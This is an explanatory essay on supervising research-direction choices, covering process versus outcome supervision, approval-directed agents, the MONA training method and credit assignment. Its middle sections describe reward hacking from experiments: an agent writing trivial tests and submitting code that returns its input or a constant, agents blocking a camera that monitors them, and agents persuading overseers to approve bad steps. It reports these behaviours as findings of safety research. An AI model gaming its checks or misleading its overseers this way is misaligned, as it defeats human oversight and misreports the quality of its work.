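# Supervising choices of research direction when results come late and the alternatives are never tried

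## What makes a choice of research direction hard to judge

A research direction is a line of work that a researcher chooses over others for a share of time, money or computing power, such as one drug target out of a dozen or one of several ways to train a language model. Researchers make these choices repeatedly, and most institutions have an overseer to judge each choice and reward, approve or block it. The overseer may be a supervisor, a grant panel, a company's head of research or an AI system.

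In the simplest case, a researcher, who may be a person or an AI agent, proposes what to do next, and an overseer rules on the proposal. The budget pays for only one option, so the rest stay untried. The ruling matters a lot because careful execution rarely makes up for a bad question. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) note in *TASTE*, a benchmark of judgement about AI safety research proposals, that a poor initial direction can waste substantial time or resources. They also found that experienced researchers often disagree about which proposals are good. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers in their study agreed with one another an estimated 53% of the time, barely more than coin tosses would give. An overseer who wants to defer to experts therefore has to choose which ones to follow.

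### Delay, the missing counterfactual and luck

Three obstacles stand in the overseer's way, and a remedy for one can leave the other two exactly where they were.

The most familiar difficulty is delay. The value of a direction may show only years after the choice, and meanwhile the overseer must rule on many more proposals without knowing how the early ones turned out. How bad this is depends on the field. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, observes that the quality of a research idea is hard to evaluate in isolation, but that in work on making AI more capable it eventually shows up as better performance on benchmarks. He compares this with a document on company culture, which nobody can score directly but which may affect profit. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, may have no equivalent measure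 that is safe to use. The most direct test of whether a powerful system is safe is to deploy it and watch, and the results may come too late to help.

The counterfactual value of a choice is what it produced minus what the best available alternative, or some stated default, would have produced. Even after waiting for the results, an overseer can observe only the first of these. A project that ends in a respectable paper looks like a success even if the same money would have produced something far better elsewhere, and a project that ends in nothing may still have been the best choice available. Sometimes another group tries the rejected option, which helps a little, but that group has different people and starts at a different time.

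Luck also makes a choice of research direction hard to judge, because the result can be better or worse than the decision deserved. Even if an overseer could try every option at once and see the results the next morning, they would have only one result per option, and luck could have affected each of them.

### An example with three directions

Suppose the budget will pay for only one of three directions, A, B or C. Each produces a fixed amount of whatever the overseer cares about if it works, and nothing if it fails.

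| Direction | Payoff if it works | Chance of working | Expected value | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| B | 20 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 36 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The expected value is the payoff times the chance of getting it. For an overseer who wants the largest total over many such decisions, B is the right choice by a wide margin, and it fails nine times in ten. (An overseer who could not survive a failure might reasonably prefer A, but that is a different goal.)

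A researcher who picks direction A will succeed nine times in ten, but each pick loses 1.1 units of value on average compared with picking B, and gains 0.9 compared with doing nothing. The counterfactual value of picking A is therefore positive or negative depending on the baseline, and no amount of data about A will settle which baseline to use.

If the overseer tries to learn from results which direction is better, there is an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) that after one run of each, A has worked and B has failed, which makes A look better even though B is. After ten runs of each, there is still a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that B has produced nothing. An overseer who counts successes and ignores their size will keep preferring A however many runs there are.

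How many runs would it take? The usual way to put the question is to ask for a test with two properties. If the two directions really had the same average payoff, the test should report a difference only 5% of the time (the significance level). If they differ by as much as A and B do, it should detect the difference 80% of the time (the power). The number of runs needed for each direction is then approximately

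n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of A + variance of B) / (difference in expected value)²

where 1.96 is the two-sided 5% cut-off of the normal distribution and 0.84 is the point with 80% of that distribution below it. A payoff x that arrives with probability p has variance x² × p × (1 − p), which gives 0.09 for A and 400 × 0.09 = 36 for B. The difference in expected value is 2.0 − 0.9 = 1.1. So

n = 7.84 × 36.09 / 1.21 ≈ 234

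Telling A from B takes 234 runs of each. Nearly all of the noise comes from B, so if the overseer already knew A's average exactly, the number of runs of B needed would fall by less than one. Telling A from C takes just under 230 runs of each because their averages are only 0.15 apart, even though their payoffs vary much less than B's.

The formula is rough for a payoff as lopsided as B's, but with 234 runs B should succeed about 23 times, which makes the approximation good enough here. The more serious problem is that nobody runs a research direction 234 times. A discovery only has to be made once, and a team that has failed twice has usually learned enough to change the odds. The overseer could instead pool choices across many topics and compare a researcher who always picks directions like A with one who always picks directions like B, but at two major choices a year, each researcher would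 need 117 years to make 234.

### Judging the result or judging the reasoning

These numbers are relevant to the distinction between outcome-based and process-based supervision, which is common in the literature on training AI systems. Outcome-based supervision judges or trains a researcher by the results of its choices, and process-based supervision does so by whether each step is well reasoned, without using the step's eventual result. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay from a non-profit that worked on machine learning for reasoning, treats the two as ends of a spectrum and gives the example of an AI system that advises a business. At the outcome end, developers train the system on business returns, so it learns to pick actions that look good in hindsight. At the process end, it learns to imitate actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor who has AI tools for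 examining each option thoroughly. A system in between might imitate the human choices and use predicted long-term returns only to break ties among options that look about equally good.

Ought's case for supervising process rather than outcomes starts from tasks where outcome data are hard or impossible to get, including alignment research. People trust some things on process alone. In Ought's example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because it consisted of well-understood modules and its deployment followed a well-understood plan.

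Judging the reasoning is harder when the choice is among A, B and C. The overseer does not have to wait for 234 runs, but does have to judge whether B's chance of success is really 0.1. If it is 0.04, B is worth 0.8 and A is the better choice. The overseer therefore has to tell a 10% chance from a 4% chance by reading a proposal. Much of the disagreement about supervising research is about whether anyone can do this, which is an empirical question.

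### "What should be tried next?" as a small question

The same difficulty arises more abstractly in factored cognition, the idea of solving a large task by splitting it into small questions that separate people, or separate copies of an AI model, can answer. In the scheme Ought described in a 2018 talk, a person receives a question and a short time to work on it, perhaps 15 minutes. They can answer it, make notes, or ask sub-questions, each of which goes to someone else who sees only what the question includes. Those people can ask sub-questions in turn, which produces a tree of questions, each with a budget that limits the size of its branch. The long-term plan was to train machine learning systems to imitate the small steps. Any bad result would then have to come from a sequence of steps that humans endorsed. Ought considered this far from a guarantee but a much better starting point than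 training on results alone.

Some tasks are easy to split into parts. Multiplying two large numbers, for example, breaks down into smaller multiplications and some addition, and anyone can check each piece. When the split isn't obvious, the scheme treats choosing one as another question. A worker can first ask "What approach should we take to problem #1?" and then ask someone to carry out the approach suggested. Ought called this kind of reasoning in some ways the most important of its examples, and noted that giving the first question a larger budget can radically change the approach.

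That first question is a choice of research direction, and checking it piece by piece helps the overseer only a little. The overseer can split the answer "try B" into how likely B is to work, how much it would be worth if it did, and what else the budget could buy. A newcomer cannot verify any of these in 15 minutes, and modest errors compound. If B's true chance and true payoff are each half of what the proposal states, B is worth 0.5, less than either A or C. Even if all the pieces are right, the list may omit a fourth direction that is better than the other three.

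Ought singled out problems as particularly challenging when they require concepts that people usually learn over an extended period, as an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook does. Research taste, the skill of judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows the outcome, plausibly depends on this kind of slow learning too. If so, splitting the judgement into 15-minute pieces may lose much of what made it good.

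*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answers. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people easily recognise a picture of a bus, even though it is hard to specify what makes it one. Human judgement is systematically flawed on the difficult ones, which the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks.

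In a footnote to a larger argument about misleading safety assessments, Bowkis and colleagues class "steering a body of research" and allocating resources between directions as fuzzy tasks, on which people make systematic errors. They take steering to involve assessing whether individual directions are worth pursuing and whether the whole body of work is broad enough. They don't measure how badly people do at it. Asking more reviewers would average out independent errors, but not systematic errors that the reviewers share. If such tasks are split into parts, Bowkis and colleagues expect some of the parts to be fuzzy too. They think splitting still helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, and they regard the extent to which that holds in alignment research as an open question.

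### AI agents that run experiments

For most of the history of science, this was a problem of managing people. It has become more pressing because AI agents now do a growing part of AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked inside one leading AI company. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on clearly defined tasks, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

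Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share of that acceleration below half, on the grounds that a company with faster researchers would also buy more computing power for their experiments. His model of research is useful here even if he is wrong about the share. He writes that software progress comes from trying ideas and seeing which ones work. Researchers, human or AI, supply the ideas and the code, and use computing power to test them. In one version of the model, which he takes from Ryan Greenblatt, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. Ten times the labour with the same computing power would then give about 3.5 times the progress. Most of the extra ideas would need the same machines, so somebody would have to choose which ones to test.

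An overseer can learn little from the evidence of acceleration about how well AI systems choose research directions, because much of it, as Lorica points out, involves tasks with clear answers. AI systems may soon be making these choices anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), relays an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic's model Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027. That extrapolation could easily be off, but Bowkis and colleagues sketch the same change of roles without a date. Early on, humans set the high-level directions and agents carry out the work. Later, the agents propose the directions, and the humans act roughly like a funding body that reviews the output of its grants.

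### Four views of what the overseer should do

Proposals for supervising these choices fall into four broad views.

- Approve the choice on its reasons. The overseer rates how useful a step will be later, before seeing any consequences (foresight approval), and the researcher answers to that rating alone, as in the AI training method MONA.
- Wait for the results and trace them back. This view accepts the delay and puts the effort into credit assignment, which means working out how much each earlier decision contributed to what eventually happened.
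- Run the alternatives as well, or choose among them by lot. The overseer pays for some options that would otherwise have gone untried and gets direct evidence about the counterfactual in return.
- Delegate within limits. The overseer gives up judging individual choices, sets a budget and some boundaries, and leaves the researcher to choose freely inside them.

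## Approving a choice on its reasons, before any result

An overseer who waits for results will learn only about the direction that was funded. When the proposals arrive, none has been tried, so the overseer can compare them all on the same terms. This is probably the best argument for judging a research decision by its reasons and ignoring its results.

The argument from luck is nearly as good. If B has a 10% chance of success, an overseer who rewards success will penalise a researcher who always picks B about nine times in ten, even when every decision was good. Once the overseer knows why the researcher chose B, they learn very little from a single failure. Failure is 90% likely if B's chance of success is 10%, as the researcher believed, and 96% likely if the chance is only 4% and the choice was a mistake.

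The overseer's judgement also doesn't have to be very good to be more reliable than a single result. Suppose the ratings are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, in the same units as the payoffs. The overseer will then wrongly rate A above B about 6% of the time, while trying each direction once and going by the results would fail to put B ahead 90% of the time. The overseer will confuse A with C much more often, about 42% of the time, but each of those mistakes lowers the expected payoff by only 0.15.

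That calculation depends heavily on the overseer's judgments being right on average. An overseer who undervalues every risky direction would do worse, and Bowkis and colleagues expect people's errors in steering research to be systematic.

Ought gives two further reasons, both about training AI systems. First, tasks like alignment research produce little outcome data, so developers who can train only on outcomes will improve AI fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as persuading people in short conversations. Second, AI systems, like people, can game outcome measures. Nobody can write down an objective like "cause no side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so developers use stand-ins that don't fully separate what is good from what seems good. For a capable enough system, compromising sensors or corrupting institutions may be an easier way to raise the score than doing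 the work. An overseer who never uses the score removes that incentive, although the system can still try to fool the overseer directly.

### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a version of this in 2014 called approval-directed agents. The agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. A chess program of this kind plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, even when other moves would win more often.

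An approval-directed agent does only what seems good to both it and its overseer, so the weaker judge of the two limits how well it can perform. This seems like a disadvantage for the overseer, but Christiano's case for the approach was mostly about what happens when something goes wrong. A capable agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from the people who could correct it. If an approval-directed agent's overseer rates carelessly, the agent will do mediocre work, and someone will probably notice. The overseer can also start with a weak agent and improve alongside it, with AI help.

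In Christiano's example, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows for sure whether it will. If the overseer always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, the agent will drive across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. The ratings have to reflect how much better or worse each option is. This matters a lot for research choices, because a panel that only sorts proposals into "likely to succeed" and "unlikely to succeed" will teach researchers to propose A.

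In Ought's 2022 essay, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun worried that process-based systems would not last. They wrote that developers can almost always do better on any single metric by tuning the whole system to raise it, and that the parts then lose their original meaning. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end had already replaced more structured ones. A research funder that knows which approved projects led to highly cited papers will similarly find it hard not to adjust the reviewers' ratings to match.

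### How MONA cuts the link to later results

In *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The method modifies reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards.

Write r(i) for the reward at step i, and let T be the last step. At each step, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises

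r(i) + E[γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i)·r(T)]

where E means the expected value and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that can make later rewards count for less. The part in square brackets produces the planning. An action that earns nothing now gets credit for the later rewards it makes possible, and the agent can learn such a plan without any human understanding why it works.

Myopic optimisation drops the brackets. The agent maximises r(i) alone, which is the same as setting γ to zero. Used by itself, this gives the agent no reason to do groundwork, so MONA adds a second term and maximises

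r(i) + approval(i)

The second term is the foresight approval, which here is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. An agent can still learn a plan with many steps, but only if the overseer sees the value of each step when the agent takes it.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues define as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and in which at least two steps are jointly necessary but not enough individually. Scoring each step doesn't prevent this alone. Many methods called process supervision score the steps but still use the final reward to train the early ones, so the agent learns a process that looks good and also produces a high final score, by whatever means. MONA doesn't use the final reward to train earlier steps. It also rules out step scores that developers compute by playing the task through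 to the end, since those scores depend on the outcome.

An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could better achieve its own objective by controlling that quantity directly. According to Theorem 3.1 of the paper, an ordinary agent choosing its action at step i has a control incentive on the state and the reward at that step and at every later step. A MONA agent has one only on the current state, the immediate reward and the approval.

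The proof uses a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. An earlier result shows that a decision has a control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to something the agent is maximising. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action affects the current state, and each state affects its own reward and the next state. The agent maximises all the rewards, so everything the action affects lies on such a path. A MONA agent choosing at step i maximises only the immediate reward and the approval, and no path runs from later states or rewards to either of these.

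The theorem covers what training rewards, but an agent might still follow a multi-step hack. It might come across a plan by chance whose every step looked good to the overseer, or it might have picked up its own aims earlier in training. The theorem also doesn't remove the agent's incentive to control the approval, since the agent would still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad step is good.

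### A, B and C under approval

Suppose a research agent has to choose among directions A, B and C. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, its reward for the choice depends only on the project's eventual score, and it needs hundreds of projects to learn that B is best. Under MONA, an overseer with accurate estimates assigns approval rewards of 0.9 to A, 2.0 to B and 0.75 to C. The agent receives 2.0 soon after choosing B and keeps it even if the project later fails.

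The estimate for B doesn't have to be exact. Because A is worth 0.9, B still ranks higher as long as the overseer puts B's chance of success above 4.5%. An overseer who puts it at 4% will teach the agent to choose A. Training won't correct this, because the agent gets no feedback even if someone tries B and it succeeds.

Suppose the agent can also cheat, because whoever pursues C designs the benchmark that will eventually score it. With an easy benchmark, C would score 5, although on average it is still worth 0.75. An ordinary agent will learn to choose C and make the benchmark easy. Under MONA, choosing C earns 0.75. When the agent later designs the benchmark, it earns whatever the overseer thinks of the design, and the score of 5 comes too late to count. The overseer may be unable to tell an easy benchmark from a hard one, but this is less of a problem because the agent no longer gains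 anything from making the benchmark easy.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that single-step reward hacking remains. Suppose the overseer from before, whose ratings are right on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, rates 100 different proposals from the agent that are all really worth 0.75. The best-rated one will get about 2.0 on average, level with B. The overseer is as accurate as before, but the agent has searched for the proposal that the overseer overrates most, and training on approval is a search of this kind.

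Farquhar and colleagues argue that a single bad step is usually easier to detect and prevent than a bad plan spread over many steps. They want designers to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. A choice of research direction is a very large step by that standard, but an overseer can spend weeks judging it.

### The test-writing experiment

One of the paper's experiments has the same structure as the benchmark example. An AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, received a programming problem in ordinary language. It first wrote ten test cases, which a fixed copy of the same model scored for validity and correctness. It then wrote code and earned reward according to how many of those tests the code passed, with a small penalty for length. Nobody scored the tests for coverage, meaning whether they would catch bad code, and the agent could exploit this gap.

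The team used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained ten agents with each method, starting from different random seeds. The model was already good at programming, so the prompt told it to be a bad programmer, which left room for improvement through training. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code flowed back to the step in which the agent wrote the tests.

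Both kinds of agent improved for the first 300 to 400 training steps, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. On a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of each word in a string, it tested only single words and the empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences and a string containing only a space. By about 500 steps the ordinary agent was hacking openly. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then submitted code that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA agent sorted the list. Later the ordinary agent settled on code that returned a constant.

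The ordinary agents scored higher than the MONA agents on the reward that the trainers could see, but lower on a separate set of good tests that neither had trained on. An overseer who looked only at the training score would therefore have picked the wrong method. The MONA agents tried hacks of this kind during training, but had no incentive to keep them.

The approval ignored coverage, the property that mattered most, but the agents still learned to write useful tests. This is encouraging for research oversight, where reviewers may be able to tell that a proposed measurement is valid but not whether it is demanding. However, the starting model probably wrote reasonable tests by default, so training with MONA only had to preserve that habit. A research agent that started without good habits would need more from its overseer. The experiment also had only two steps, and results arrived within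 minutes.

### How accurate the overseer has to be

For longer sequences, Farquhar and colleagues used a toy problem called Camera Dropbox. An agent has up to 50 steps to move around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The hack is to block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

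Because the problem is small, the team could compute ideal approval. They found the best behaviour under a reward that counts the second box as −1, and used the expected future reward of that behaviour as the approval. They then added random noise to simulate a worse overseer, and varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised.

With perfect approval, an agent that optimised one step at a time did the intended thing. The more steps an agent optimised over, the more likely it was to block the camera. Noisier approval made the one-step agent less reliable. But even with a lot of noise, the team could find an intermediate horizon at which the agent performed well and didn't hack.

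That intermediate setting generalises the method. If the agent's own optimisation covers M further steps, it maximises

E[r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + … + γ^M·r(i+M)] + approval(i+M+1)

An overseer of research might reward a team for what it can measurably show over the next few months and rely on their own judgement for everything after that. A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable and gives it more room to hack its reward, but the relationship isn't smooth. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent earns 91 if it optimises over one step and −91 if it optimises over two.

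The finding about noise covers only random noise with an average of zero, which makes the same generous assumption that approval is right on average. In the paper's appendix, very noisy approval, with a standard deviation of 0.9 where a whole box is worth 1, was worse at preventing reward hacking than no approval at all, although agents without approval needed a longer horizon before they could solve the task.

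In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, independent researcher Heath (2026) looked at what happens when the approval comes from a model that has to learn what to approve. Heath first took the baseline from the original team's released data. Under ordinary training, a neural-network agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With ideal approval, it hacked in 0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

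Heath then replaced the ideal approval with two simple classifiers trained on sampled episodes. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the difference between the two estimates served as the approval. The agent trained with the best of these learned approvers never hacked, but it did the intended thing in only 11.9% of episodes and did neither in the other 88%.

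| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approver | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, while the original agents had about a million. Most of Heath's settings also had only one run each. With about 650 times as much training, the agent might learn the task, or it might learn to hack. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at nearly everything gets few chances to block a camera, so the zero is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Because the agent had so little training, the 11.9% is also weak evidence that learned approval is useless.

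The set-up was also easier than research would be in one respect, because Heath's classifiers learned from episodes that someone could label with certainty as intended behaviour or a hack. Overseers of research seldom have such labels for past projects, and those they do have may have taken a decade to arrive.

### Who may do the forecasting

An overseer who can't tell a 10% chance from a 4% chance can ask a better forecaster. Farquhar and colleagues appear to allow this. They write that approval can take a lot of resources and might come from prediction markets (in which people bet on what will happen and the price serves as a forecast), forecasting tournaments or entire research projects. The main requirement is that approval not depend on the actual outcome of the agent's action.

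About three months later, in a post answering questions about the paper, the team set a different limit on the overseer. They wrote that the overseer cannot use a highly accurate predictor, such as a prediction market, to see the future and then rate whether they like it, because that would bring back the incentive for multi-step reward hacking.

The paper contains the beginnings of this second position. It ranks six sources of approval, roughly from safest to least safe, and puts the powerful predictor third. Here is the ranking applied to the choice among A, B and C.

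| Where the approval comes from | When B earns a high rating |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the job themselves | When the overseer could carry B out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step is, assuming the agent carries on | When the overseer can see why B would help |
| A more powerful predictor, such as a market or a research team | When the predictor expects B to do well |
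| The overseer finishes the job, in a simulator or for real | When B does well in the overseer's hands |
| The agent finishes the job in a simulator | When B does well in simulation |
| The agent finishes the job for real | When B does well, as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

In one of the team's experiments, reward hacking returned when they computed the approval from simulated outcomes. A sufficiently good forecast has much the same effect. If a market priced each direction's eventual score in the earlier version of C with the easy benchmark, good traders would foresee that whoever pursues C will make the benchmark easy, and they would price C at 5. An overseer who used that price as approval would reward the hack years before it happened. The traders' forecast would be accurate, but their task was only to predict the score, not to judge whether it would be deserved.

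According to the paper's theorem on ideal approval, a MONA agent will behave optimally if the approval equals the expected future reward under the best possible behaviour. "Optimally" here means by the reward as the designers wrote it, so if that reward gives 5 for C with an easy benchmark, approval based on ideal foresight will lead the agent to choose C. In Camera Dropbox, the team avoided this problem by computing the approval from a corrected reward, in which the second box counted against the agent.

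The rule's effect depends on which version a research overseer adopts. If the rule accepts any forecaster that hasn't seen the results, a funder can pay for as much accuracy as it likes, and the protection weakens as accuracy improves. If the overseer has to understand why a direction would help, the protection holds, but the approval is only as good as the overseer's understanding, which may not be good enough for a direction like B.

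A workable compromise is probably to have forecasters answer narrow questions that are hard to game, such as whether a particular compound will bind to its target, while the overseer decides what a success would be worth. This keeps the question that the agent could corrupt out of the market. It works only if someone splits the decision up correctly and the narrow questions are the ones that matter.

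A slower version of the same leak is harder to avoid because human overseers learn from experience. Someone who has watched ten projects with easy benchmarks score well may start to approve of similar projects. MONA doesn't train the agent for future approval, so the agent gains nothing from arranging this, but the overseer's taste still drifts towards whatever has scored well.

### Trial and error that the overseer cannot follow

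Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, raises the most serious doubt about whether an agent supervised in this way could do research at all. He wrote before the MONA paper, about a version of the proposal he got from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, and later added "MONA" to his title because he considered the two the same idea. He grants the proposal's claim that training won't teach an agent to seek power in the real world if it never rewards the agent for what its actions led to there. But he expects this kind of training to make advanced systems much less capable.

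Byrnes starts by pointing out how strange such an agent would be. A bored employee who doesn't care about the company still knows that there will be a meeting next week and that people answer emails. The agent's training gives it no reason to care about any of that. He compares the agent to someone who believes, before sending each email, that the world is about to end and that their boss will then judge the email without ever sending it.

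Suppose this agent is designing an aeroplane. Deep into the project, it proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but an overseer who hasn't been doing the work can't tell. The agent doesn't care whether the aeroplane flies, so the overseer can't just confirm that the proposal is reasonable, but has to pick it out of a thousand or a million others that look about as reasonable and would achieve nothing. Byrnes thinks an overseer could do that only by redoing a large part of the project.

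The problem is worse for steps meant to find something out, as most experiments are. In another of Byrnes's examples, an agent working on laser sensors for cars says it is unsure how to calculate a legal safety limit and asks to buy the official standard for $225. The value of the purchase depends on what the agent already knows, which the overseer can't see. The agent may know the answer and be asking because the request looks conscientious. Approval therefore selects for steps that look to the overseer as if they would resolve the agent's confusion, and Byrnes thinks these are very different from steps that actually would.

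MONA leaves more room for trial and error than the objection suggests, which partly answers it. An agent can run an experiment, look at the result and propose something different, and the overseer can look at the same result before rating the new proposal. Failures can therefore inform later choices within a project, as long as the result isn't used to reward the choice of the first experiment. But the agent doesn't develop what sounds a lot like research taste, a habit of running the kinds of experiment that tend to give useful results for reasons nobody has put into words. Ordinary training would build that habit over thousands of projects.

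Farquhar and colleagues also point out that evaluating a plan is easier than coming up with one and carrying it out, so the overseer doesn't need to be as good as the agent. They prove that if the approval equals the expected future reward of an expert's way of working, a MONA agent will do at least as well as that expert. Byrnes had predicted that the agent would do much worse than its boss would alone. The theorem doesn't quite answer him, because it assumes that the overseer can value every step correctly, including the email to the bolt supplier, which he doubts.

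Byrnes's objection seems strongest for small steps deep inside a project and weaker for the choice of project. A laboratory picks a new direction perhaps twice a year, so an overseer can spend weeks learning the background to that choice, but nobody can do the same for each of the 10,000 small decisions that follow. An organisation could approve directions based on the reasons for them and supervise the daily work in some other way, though the rewards for that work would then shape what the agent does with the direction. Byrnes worried that his complaints might have good answers he hadn't looked hard enough for.

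### Move 37

In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from DeepMind, beat the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players at first took its 37th move in the second game for a blunder, and people understood only after the game that it was brilliant. No human overseer would have approved it in advance, and Byrnes uses it as an example of what approval rules out. Farquhar and colleagues agree that the move would have been difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

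The loss could be serious in research, where some of the most valuable directions look wrong to nearly everyone at first. If B's true chance of success is 10% and every competent reviewer estimates it at 2%, B gets a rating of 0.4 and ranks last.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that Move 37 was safe to learn because the rules of Go define winning perfectly. When the measure of success might be wrong, a baffling strategy with a high score could be a discovery or an exploit of a flaw in the measure. Overseers can't count on being able to tell which it is, or even on noticing that they need to ask. MONA gives up such discoveries to avoid such exploits. The team thought this was a bad trade for the AI agents of early 2025, because the possible harm was still limited, and advised developers to monitor for reward hacking instead. They meant MONA for systems well beyond human ability.

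By the same reasoning, whether an overseer insists on understanding an approach before approving it should depend on the problem. A computer can check a formal proof however odd the idea behind it, so insisting on understanding the idea first would rule out many good approaches for very little added protection. But much of alignment research has no trustworthy score, so an overseer should worry when a direction looks wrong but measures well.

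In research, unlike in Go, the agent can explain its choice. An agent that favours B can write ten pages on why B's chances are five times better than they look, and may persuade a reviewer who started at 2%. Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to make its case before the overseer rates the step, but they warn that this makes single-step reward hacking more likely, since a persuasive argument for a bad direction earns the same approval as a sound argument for a good one. Byrnes expects the explanations to grow more elaborate with training and gradually become manipulation, and even disinformation where the overseer can't check them. An explanation can therefore justify approving a surprising direction only to the extent that the overseer can verify it.

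## Waiting for results and tracing them back to the choice

An overseer who waits for the result doesn't have to verify the researcher's explanation. Reviewers who put B's chance of success at 2% when it is really 10% will never approve it, but a researcher who can pick B anyway, and is rewarded for whatever it produces, doesn't need to persuade them. A single success should then change the reviewers' minds, because it is five times as likely if B's chance is 10% as at 2%. A single failure should barely change their estimate. Results can therefore correct the dismissal of a good long shot, which is the hardest mistake to correct when reviewers must approve the choice first.

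*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that AI agents working on an open research problem at Anthropic succeeded in many directions that the people running the experiment had expected to fail. This is some evidence that overseers can misjudge a direction before they see results. But an overseer who relies on results has to work out which decision produced them, and what would have happened otherwise, after seeing only one course of events.

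### Dividing the credit

AI researchers have called this the credit-assignment problem since at least 1961, when the standard examples were programs for chess and draughts. A game's win or loss results from a very large number of decisions inside the program. Dividing the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth, works only when the decisions contribute more or less independently, and in hard problems they don't.

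Friedberg's learning machine, from the same period, shows how badly simple rules can fail. It generated random programs of 64 instructions, ran them, and reinforced the individual instructions that had appeared in successful ones. It learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have. An instruction is useful only in combination with the right others, so crediting single instructions taught the machine very little. The success of a research direction also depends on other choices, such as the method the team used and the people it hired.

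The early remedy was to reward progress along the way. Samuel's draughts program corrected itself after each move instead of waiting for the end of the game. It did this using the difference between its quick evaluation of the position and the evaluation it got by looking several moves ahead. Most later methods also replace the distant result with an estimate.

### The difference reward

The cleanest definition of the credit for a choice is its counterfactual value, which researchers on multi-agent learning call the difference reward,

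D = G(what happened) − G(the same history with a default choice)

where G is the value of a whole history to the overseer. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, an early statement of the idea by Wolpert and Tumer, the difference reward appears as the "Wonderful Life" reward, after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

The expected value of D for A, B and C depends on the default. In the last column, the default is how a researcher usually chooses: A half the time, B a fifth of the time and C the rest. These choices are worth 1.075 on average.

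| Choice | Default: do nothing | Default: A | Default: the researcher's usual mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | −0.175 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.925 |
| C | 0.75 | −0.15 | −0.325 |

B comes first and C last in every column. *COSAC* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents that act in turn, includes a short proof that the ranking is the same for every default that doesn't depend on the choice under review. The overseer subtracts the same number from the value of every option, so it cancels in a comparison of any two. The default still changes the sign of the scores for A and C, which matters if the overseer funds only gains. It also has to be fixed in advance, because otherwise a researcher who picks C and compares it with doing nothing scores 0.75, while a colleague who picks A, the better choice, and compares it with C scores 0.15.

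Even if we knew exactly how the untried project would have turned out, luck could still hide which choice was better. If a researcher picks B and the default is A, then 81% of the time B fails where A would have worked, and D is −1. D still averages 1.1 because B succeeds one time in ten, and D is then 19 or 20. If the same luck determined both outcomes, so that B never worked unless A would have too, the number of comparisons needed to tell them apart would fall only from 234 to about 231, because nearly all of the variation in D comes from B.

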